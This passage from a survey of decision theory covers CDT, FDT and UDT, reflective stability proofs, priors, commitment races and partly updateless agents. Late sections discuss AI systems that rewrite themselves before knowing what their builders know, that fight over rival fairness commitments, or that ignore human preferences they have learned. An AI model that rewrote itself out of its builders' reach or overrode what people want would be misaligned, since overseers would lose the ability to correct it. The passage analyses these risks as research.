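The CDT agent does well here partly because his father followed FDT. If his father had been a causal decision theorist facing the same choice, the agent would not have been born. Whether FDT does worse in this case therefore depends on whether one compares two sons of the same father or two families that each follow one theory throughout.

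Schwarz suggests changing what agents care about and leaving the decision theory alone. In his version of the prisoner's dilemma, a woman and her clone each get one year in prison if both stay silent and five if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten. If the woman cares about her clone's years in prison as much as her own, she wants to minimize the total. If the clone stays silent, the total is two years if the woman also stays silent and ten if she confesses. If the clone confesses, the total is ten either way. Staying silent is therefore the dominant act, and a CDT agent stays silent. Likewise, a proud man who would rather be ruined than submit will refuse to pay the blackmailer.

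Such agents do well without believing anything unusual about predictions, but only someone who builds or raises an agent can use this method. A selfish adult who is content with her values has no reason to acquire new ones once the occasion has come.

### Time slices

The argument from precommitment assumes that the person who would have wanted the bond and the person who must now act are one agent with one standard of success. The philosopher Brian Hedden denies this in his theory of time-slice rationality (2015), which holds that what is rational for someone at a given time does not depend on what she believed, planned or did at other times. DiGiovanni uses the theory to argue against updatelessness. On this view, the traveller in the desert and the traveller in the city are different decision-makers because they have different evidence, though they share most of their values. The earlier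 one may have to influence or coordinate with the later one, just as she would with another person. If their choices together lead to a loss that both would have liked to avoid, neither has necessarily chosen badly.

On this view, the earlier traveller should bind the later one if she can. But an intention does not bind anyone, and it no more obliges the later traveller to carry it out than one person's endorsement of a social norm obliges others to follow it. DiGiovanni considers the reply that people often make their future selves do unwelcome things, such as going to the gym. In those cases, the earlier effort of will changes how the later self feels about the options. It is harder to imagine an effort of will that would stop someone in front of two open boxes from wanting the extra thousand dollars.

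DiGiovanni answers Carlsmith's question with a similar case. Suppose the traveller's mother, who values her daughter's life as much as the daughter does, meets her and the driver in the city. The frail, harmless driver demands that the mother burn five dollars. Nobody would ask why the mother doesn't just burn the money.

But the comparison overlooks that the driver rescued the daughter because of what he expected her, not her mother, to do. If he had stopped only because he foresaw that the mother would burn the money, the mother would be in the same position as the hitchhiker, and a logical decision theorist would tell her to burn it. The example therefore shows only that sharing someone's values is not by itself a reason to pay.

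Time-slice rationality also has its own drawback. The CDT agent who pays 20 cents to avoid being offered two boxes the next day, when he could simply have refused them, loses money for certain, yet on this view neither of his two selves made a mistake. DiGiovanni accepts such results, and even accepts that it may be reasonable to persuade oneself beforehand that updatelessness is correct. But he worries that people will then apply it where it brings no benefit, because no earlier self existed who could have wanted to be bound, or because they mistake an intention for a real commitment.

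### Keeping faith with a past self

One proposed way to end the stand-off is to give up the claim that taking Left is the rational response to the bomb. On this proposal, logical decision theories describe what it would have been good to commit to, and ordinary decision theory determines which act is best now. The agent resolves once, as early as she can, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. From then on, she acts out of loyalty to the self who made the resolution. Someone who pays the driver for this reason can admit that she would be better off keeping the money, just as people who keep a promise often admit that they would be better off breaking it.

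This makes the behaviour easier to understand, but it is unclear how strong a reason the loyalty provides. Levy considers the similar idea that an intention to drink the toxin is a promise to oneself. He replies that the promise's only purpose was to win the money, which it has done, and that breaking it harms nobody. If the agent cares about loyalty for its own sake, it is one of her values, and the case resembles that of Schwarz's proud man who refuses to pay. CDT would then recommend paying the driver as long as staying loyal was worth more than 1,000 dollars to her. It would recommend taking Left only if she valued staying loyal at almost a trillion dollars.

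The resolution may also come too late. The predictor in Bomb died long ago, so a resolution the agent makes today cannot have influenced him or his simulation of her. A CDT agent making such a resolution would leave out predictions that the resolution could not affect, as Son-of-CDT does. To include them, she would already have to accept that her choice matters to a prediction it does not cause, a claim the loyalty reading was supposed to make unnecessary.

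### Acts, policies and agents

MacAskill traces much of the dispute to an ambiguity about what a decision theory assesses. One can assess acts, rules, dispositions or whole agents. One can also assess an act directly, by its own results, or indirectly, by whether it follows from the best rule. Some moral philosophers judge sets of rules by their consequences and acts by whether they conform to the best set, so they accept that a right act may have worse results than a wrong one. MacAskill thinks Yudkowsky and Soares mostly judge acts indirectly, while followers of CDT and EDT judge them directly. If so, the theories answer different questions, and it is odd to treat them as rivals.

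His alternative, global causal decision theory, assesses everything directly, including both acts and dispositions. In a prisoner's dilemma, it may be right to defect and also right to be someone who cooperates, if others can tell what sort of person one is. Premise 4 then fails, because the best disposition can produce an act that is not the best one. If instead acts are right only when they follow from the best policy, premise 4 is true by definition, and one has to accept that the agent should take the box with the bomb.

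MacAskill adds that FDT is not the procedure people should actually use, because nobody could run its calculations from moment to moment and people do better with rough rules of thumb. Demski replies that one can assess what an agent's algorithm should return for one particular set of inputs, rather than assess a whole procedure, and that limits on calculation then matter much less. He also denies that assessing procedures, policies and acts separately answers the argument from precommitment, since he thinks the best procedures should follow the best policies, and the best policies should lead to the best acts.

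Global CDT does not always recommend the disposition that FDT agents have. It evaluates a disposition by the effects of having it. A disposition to pay drivers is worth having before one gets lost in the desert. A disposition to take Left could have helped the agent only if she had it in time to affect the simulation. If the predictor ran the simulation before she was born, the disposition could not have helped her at any point in her life. In that case, global CDT recommends neither taking Left nor being disposed to take it.

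## Are logical decision theories themselves reflectively stable?

Followers of CDT have reason to replace their theory. Defenders of updateless decision theory (UDT) say that its followers have no such reason, but their claim was a conjecture for fifteen years. Abram Demski knew of no proof in August 2024, and he and two colleagues published one seven months later.

### The argument for stability

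Demski and colleagues consider UDT 1.1, whose followers choose a whole policy by its expected utility on a prior, meaning the probabilities they held before observing anything. Some of the acts available to such an agent are rewritings, which fix what she will do on a later occasion. The proof assumes that each rewriting has a sham version that looks the same from outside. A robot could solder a new circuit into itself, for example, or only go through the motions. The argument then runs as follows:

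1. Take any policy that includes a rewriting, such as "on Monday, solder in a circuit that makes me take one box on Wednesday".
2. Replace the rewriting with its sham version, and write the act it would have forced into the policy: "on Monday, pretend to solder, and on Wednesday take one box".
3. Both policies produce the same outward behaviour. If payoffs depend only on outward behaviour, the two have the same expected utility.
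4. The policy with the sham was already on the agent's list. So she never strictly prefers a policy that involves rewriting herself.

A CDT agent cannot use this argument, because she will decide again on Wednesday and take both boxes unless the circuit stops her. A UDT agent will carry out the policy she chose, so she gains nothing from the circuit. She may still be indifferent between soldering and pretending, but indifference gives her no reason to change.

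The proof relies on three main assumptions. The agent scores every policy by one fixed prior, her payoffs depend only on her policy, and she can compute the score of every policy. The second assumption, fairness, excludes problems in which someone punishes her for how she decides. Any proof of stability has to assume fairness, but the other two assumptions are harder to accept.

### Too many policies to score

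Ten yes-or-no readings give 1,024 possible observations. If an agent can choose between two acts after each observation, it has 2¹⁰²⁴ possible policies, a number with more than 300 digits. No real agent could compare them all, and Demski and colleagues call their theorem "not very satisfying" partly for this reason. An agent that chooses its whole policy in one calculation also never has to trust a later self. Demski and colleagues prefer a standard that Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff set in 2013, under which a proof should cover an agent that cannot predict what its later self will do but trusts that self because of how it decides.

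UDT 1.0 comes closer to this, because its followers choose one response at a time. But they can fail to coordinate their responses, which gives them a reason to rewrite themselves to follow UDT 1.1. The simplest proof for UDT 1.0 assumes that such failures do not arise.

A more ambitious version, which lets the agent reason about her own procedure without knowing which acts it will return, needs several further assumptions. Two are that each rewriting may fix only one later response, and that the agent can judge how good her later choice will be as accurately as if she already knew what it was. Demski and colleagues compare this second requirement to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before finding the move, and admit that it almost breaks the standard they set out to meet.

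### When should she stop updating?

The proof holds for any prior, so stability alone does not determine which prior an agent should use. Suppose an agent updates normally until noon, and from then on follows the policy that looked best at noon. Cole Wyeth's *Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents* (2025) describes a predictor, Omega, who offers 10 dollars if a fair coin lands tails. If it lands heads, Omega pays 1,000 dollars, but only to someone who would have refused the 10 dollars on tails.

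If the agent hasn't seen the coin by noon, a policy of leaving the 10 dollars is worth 500 dollars to her and a policy of taking it is worth 5. She will therefore leave the money even after she sees tails. If she learned at eleven that the coin had landed tails, leaving the money is worth nothing to her, so she takes it. She is stable from noon onwards in both cases. But in the second case, if she had known about the offer at ten, before seeing the coin, she would have paid up to 495 dollars to make her later self leave the money.

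Wyeth thinks that powerful agents who can rewrite themselves will become updateless in this way, but only for future decisions, because he sees no strong reason for them to disregard what they already know. Their cut-off would differ from that of Son-of-CDT, which takes both boxes if the agent's rewriting could not influence the predictor. An agent who stops updating at noon can take one box even if the predictor finished years earlier, provided that she recognises the logical link between her choice and his forecast and did not know by noon what was in the box.

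Updateless decision theorists disagree about how early the prior should be. Wyeth spent a week discussing the question with many of them and found no settled answer. The strongest view is that the prior should come from before the agent existed, since someone may have examined her code when deciding whether to create her. A prior from that point could rest only on pure reason. An earlier prior lets her keep more of the commitments that would have been useful, but it also makes her act on less knowledge.

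### A digit of pi

Nesov's Omega tosses a coin, but he could use a distant binary digit of pi instead. Suppose he asks for $100 if the digit is 1, and if it is 0 he pays $10,000 to anyone who would have paid had it been 1. An agent who hasn't calculated the digit gives each value a probability of one half, so a policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950, the same as with the coin.

An agent with unlimited computing power would always have known the digit, so if it is 1, a policy of paying is worth −100. The stability proof depends on assuming unlimited computing power, and that assumption also removes the puzzle. A limited agent cannot avoid this kind of uncertainty, because she doesn't know what her own algorithm will return, which is itself a mathematical fact. *Updateless Decision Theory* therefore treats a theory of logical uncertainty as essential to stating UDT in full.

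Real agents improve their mathematical beliefs by thinking, and their early beliefs may be very poor. Demski and colleagues note that an agent who uses logical induction to judge unproved claims can begin with almost any beliefs. If she keeps every commitment that those beliefs would have favoured, her commitments will be close to arbitrary.

They illustrate what she should do instead with a biased coin. Omega asks for 10 dollars on tails and pays 100 on heads. The agent does not know the bias, and every bias is equally likely, but she sees several practice tosses first. How she should use them depends on what Omega considers:

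- If he asks only what she would have done after seeing these same practice tosses, she should use them to estimate the bias. Paying is better if the chance of tails is below 10/11.
- If he pays in proportion to how often she would have paid over all the practice tosses she might have seen, she should ignore them. Each case in which she is willing to pay adds 0.5 × 100 = 50 to her expected winnings, weighted by the probability of that case, and costs her at most 10.

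UDT 1.1 gives both answers without adjustment, because its followers act on the evidence unless their prior gives them a reason not to. Demski and colleagues want an agent to treat calculations the same way, so that poor early beliefs do little harm once she has thought for longer. They do not yet know how to achieve this. It is unclear what should count as an "observation" when an agent learns by thinking. If it is her entire state of belief, a full description of that state is far longer than any claim she has yet assigned a probability.

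### A prior she cannot outgrow

A bad prior can also cause trouble without any mathematics. In *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024), Demski imagines that Omega returns every week to ask the agent for another 100 dollars because of the same coin toss. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have paid her 10,000 dollars every week. By her prior, paying each week is as good a policy as paying the first time, so she keeps paying forever. After 100 weeks she has paid 10,000 dollars over a toss whose result she has known for almost two years.

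Demski's other case is Lizard World, where the agent might have found herself instead of on Earth. The lizards there reward anyone whose policy is to refuse Omega on Earth. Let ℓ be the prior probability of Lizard World and R the reward. In expectation, paying Omega is worth 4,950(1 − ℓ) and refusing is worth ℓR. If R is 5,000,000, a probability of one in a thousand is enough to make refusing better, because refusing is then worth 5,000 and paying about 4,945.

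The lizards play the same part as No-mega, the being who rewards people for refusing Omega. Even if the agent lives on Earth for decades and becomes certain that there are no lizards, she will still refuse, because she scores her policies by the prior. To learn about an unfamiliar world, an agent needs a broad prior, which gives some probability to many strange possibilities, and any of these might also reward refusal. Demski concludes that the usual claim that UDT "solves" counterfactual mugging assumes that the agent has already learned which problem she faces and that nothing else in her prior interferes.

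None of this makes her unstable, because by her own prior she is doing the best she can and does not want to change. Demski imagines a Bayesian who argues that an agent must trust her prior, since it is the most accurate description of the world she can give. Demski replies that one can trust beliefs without being able to write them down. Alice can think Bob's beliefs are more accurate than hers because he has seen more, without knowing what they are. Likewise, an agent may expect her later beliefs to be better than her present ones. With unlimited computation, she could plan a response to every belief she might come to hold, but otherwise she may do better by her own standards if she leaves some decisions to her later self.

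### Commitment races

Other agents make early commitments more dangerous. In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) describes how agents who care only about consequences can gain by making commitments before they know much about each other. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight at each other, and the first to throw out her steering wheel forces the other to swerve. If both throw out their wheels at once, they crash.

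Suppose that two agents have 10 dollars to divide and get nothing if their demands add up to more. Each can commit herself at the start to demanding 9, or wait and respond to what the other does. If both wait, they split the money equally. Someone who waits and then meets a firm demand for 9 accepts 1. An agent's winnings are:

| | The other commits | The other waits |
|---|---|---|
| She commits | 0 | 9 |
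| She waits | 1 | 5 |

Let p be the probability she assigns to the other agent committing. Committing is worth 9(1 − p) and waiting is worth p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − 4p, so committing is better if p is below 0.8. If both agents begin with p = 0.2, each expects 7.2 from committing and 4.2 from waiting, so both commit and get nothing.

Two exact copies who follow a logical decision theory would avoid this. Each knows that the other will choose as she does, so she compares 0 from both committing with 5 from both waiting, and waits. Agents who only resemble each other are less safe. Suppose an agent gives probability k to the other's choice mirroring hers, and otherwise puts the chance that the other commits at 0.2. Committing is then better when 3(1 − k) > 5k, or k < 3/8.

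Becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, as Kokotajlo observes, and agents have a reason to do it early. The order in which the agents think matters more than the chronological order of events. An agent who works out that the other will demand 9 has learned as much as if she had seen the demand, and she may wish she had committed before thinking it through.

Yudkowsky replied in the discussion of Kokotajlo's essay that only foolish agents would be caught this way. An agent who considers 5 dollars fair and faces a demand for 6 should accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other player then expects slightly less than 5 dollars and gains nothing by demanding more. In the example above, she would accept a demand for 9 dollars slightly less than 5/9 of the time. This removes the advantage of committing, but if the other player has committed anyway, she gives up her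 remaining dollar almost half the time.

The method works best if the players agree on what is fair. Kokotajlo imagined two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullies but use different formulas for a fair division. When they meet years later, each regards the other's demand as bullying, and they fight. He thought sensible agents would probably handle such cases well, and worried more about systems that make commitments early, while still naive. Wei Dai was less hopeful. He did not know how to turn Yudkowsky's answer for one game into a general decision theory, and Yudkowsky agreed that he could not derive it from first principles.

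### Learning without acting on what one learns

Martín Soto, who had worked with Demski on a version of UDT for mathematical uncertainty, argued in February 2024 that updatelessness leaves most of these problems unsolved. He sees a trade-off between using new information and being protected from exploitation. An agent who lets her acts depend on new information can respond better to the world, but others who foresee this can exploit it, as a driver who has thrown out her steering wheel exploits one who watches the road.

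Soto argues that an agent can't escape the problem by learning everything and then deciding which information to use. If her decision depends on what she has learned, others can exploit that too. If it doesn't, she is still relying on her earlier beliefs. By his account, only a completely updateless agent is stable, and she has to rely entirely on beliefs she held when she knew least. He thought it less likely than not that most superintelligent systems would settle on the same high degree of updatelessness and avoid commitment races.

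Yudkowsky objected in the discussion that an updateless agent never needs to stay ignorant. Such an agent responds to each observation as its past self would have wanted, so learning something cannot hurt it unless someone punishes it for knowing. An agent that selects policies therefore has no use for a blindfold in front of the transparent boxes.

Soto accepted the point and said that his argument did not depend on fear of information. The agent must still decide in advance, using only her prior, which of her acts should depend on what she learns. Two agents with different priors can each choose the policy they judge best and still end up in conflict. Yudkowsky expects sufficiently intelligent agents to find a way to coordinate, but Soto compares the task to beating a copy of oneself at Go, which does not get easier as one improves, because the copy improves too.

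Both positions are compatible with the stability theorem. An agent can be certain that her policy was the best bet given her prior, and so not want to change it, even though it is making both her and her opponent lose.

### The designer's point of view

Wyeth argued in two 2025 essays that UDT demands too much consistency. An agent that was once wrong about a mathematical claim could follow a foolish policy forever, because it must stay consistent with that earlier belief. His later essay, *Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents*, answers supporters of UDT who often ask why anyone should build agents that update at all if those agents want to stop updating as soon as they can.

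Wyeth answers that the builders know things that the agent's prior leaves out. If they already know that Omega's coin landed tails, a policy of paying is worth −$100 to them, while the agent values it at $4,950. Wyeth calls such payments a tax that the agent pays to universes its builders know are not theirs. The agent would keep paying however much experience it gained, because it does not revise its prior. Wyeth would consider a powerful AI system of this kind an alignment failure even if it could afford the payments.

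Someone who accepts UDT could reply that the builders should be updateless too, and should judge the policy without using their knowledge of the coin. Wyeth thinks this would help only if the builders' prior and the system's were nearly identical, and he doubts that there is one correct prior for everyone to share.

Wyeth therefore wants AI systems to go on updating at least until they know as much as their builders. The builders could either stop them from rewriting themselves before then or give them a prior that makes them cautious about rewriting. He accepts that the first method produces an unstable agent, but does not think this is a terrible problem. He recommends that people who are tempted to adopt UDT themselves use a recent set of beliefs as the prior, perhaps everything they know now. He adds that people cannot be sure of keeping to such a decision.

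An agent who becomes updateless late would still have many of the advantages that UDT's supporters want. She would pay the driver in the desert and refuse a sufficiently accurate blackmailer, if she had not yet met them when she stopped updating. She would lose the benefits of commitments about facts she already knew, which are the commitments Wyeth objects to.

### Dai's doubts

By 2023 Wei Dai was no longer sure that UDT was "on the right track". In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, he suggests that UDT's supporters should have presented it to philosophers as a source of new problems rather than as a clear advance. Besides commitment races, he lists several problems he had failed to solve before he mostly stopped working on decision theory.

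One problem for UDT concerns selfishness. Suppose a selfish agent is about to be copied, and the original can then pay 1 dollar so that the copy receives 3. If she thinks she is equally likely to find herself as either, she values a policy of paying at 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1. Once she knows that she is the original, paying is worth −1 to her. So before the copying, she would want to commit to paying. UDT avoids this by assuming that agents have no preferences about which person is "me". But people do seem to have such preferences, and Dai does not know how the theory should apply to them.

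Another problem arises in a population where most agents follow UDT, a few follow CDT, and nobody can tell which is which. Random pairs play a single prisoner's dilemma. With Soares and Fallenstein's payoffs and one CDT agent in ten, the UDT agents cooperate and average 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, while the CDT agents defect and average 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. The "Why aren't you rich?" objection, usually raised against CDT, therefore applies to UDT here.

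A UDT agent in this population still has no reason to change her theory, so it is stable here, even though her neighbours do better with another. If her procedure led her to defect, it would lead the other UDT agents to defect too, and each of them would get 1.

Dai also points out that UDT assumes an agent can read her own source code. People cannot do this, so it is unclear how they should work out which other decisions are logically linked to theirs.

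### Partly updateless agents

Several proposals try to keep some of the benefits of updatelessness while allowing the agent to learn. Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* describes an agent who, at time t, follows the policy recommended by her beliefs at an earlier time f(t). Because f(t) grows without limit, she eventually stops relying on any given set of old beliefs.

Suppose the agent always uses her beliefs from a year ago. If Omega tosses a new coin every week, she pays whenever he asks, because a year ago she gave each side an even chance. If he keeps returning about one old coin, she pays for a year and then stops. Before the toss, however, she would have expected to gain $4,950 from each further week of being willing to pay, so she would have paid to bind her later selves to continue. Demski does not offer this as a final rule, and he leaves open whether a broad prior could let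 an ordinary UDT agent learn in a similar way without updating.

A participant in the discussion of Soto's essay preferred to update on calculations but stay updateless about observations. Such an agent can think as much as she likes without worrying that she should have committed herself first, and she still pays when Omega uses a coin. If Omega uses a digit of pi instead, she refuses to pay once she has calculated that the digit is 1, even though she would have paid up to 4,950 before the calculation to be bound to pay. Soto doubted that calculation can always be separated from observation, and pointed out that other agents might still exploit anyone who updates on calculations.

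Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025) takes a different approach, which starts from an AI system that has to learn what people want. In his example, people value either rainbows or puppies, and the system initially gives each possibility a probability of one half. It will soon find out which is true. Filling a universe with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. People might care only about their own universe, or they might care equally about the one in which the other possibility is true. The system's four policies have these expected values:

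| Policy | People care about their own universe | People care about both |
|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Make what people turn out to value | 95 | 95 |
| Make what they turn out not to value | 0 | 95 |

In the middle column, a UDT system learns what people want and provides it. In the right-hand column, it makes rainbows even after learning that people want puppies.

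Demski proposes treating the choice of policy as a bargain between the possibilities. The fallback is what an agent who updates would do. The system departs from it only for a policy that leaves no possibility worse off by that possibility's own measure, and among such policies it picks the one with the largest product of gains. In the example, every extra puppy means fewer rainbows, so there is nothing to trade, and the system keeps to the fallback and makes what people turn out to value.

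By the original prior, this policy is worth 95 and making only rainbows is worth 100. A system that judged its rule by that prior would give up as much as 5 to replace the rule. Demski notes that one can always find another prior by which the bargained policy is best. Here, that prior gives rainbows a probability of 9/19 (about 47 per cent), at which all four policies tie. The system is therefore stable if it judges itself by the adjusted prior, but not if it uses the original one.

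One commenter thought that always making rainbows was the right answer, because rainbows take fewer resources to make and people in the example don't mind which universe gets them. Demski replied that this would be right if the even odds described what people want, but he meant them to describe uncertainty about what people want. In that case, a system that discovers what people want and ignores it risks an avoidable catastrophe.

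The method also has a technical weakness that Demski acknowledges. If two of the possibilities have exactly opposed utilities, any gain for one is a loss for the other. The product of gains is then zero for every policy that leaves neither of them worse off, so the method does not rank any such policy above the fallback. If the set of possibilities is broad enough, each will have its opposite, and no bargain can improve on updating. The system may then update, and it will have the same reasons to bind itself as any other agent that updates.
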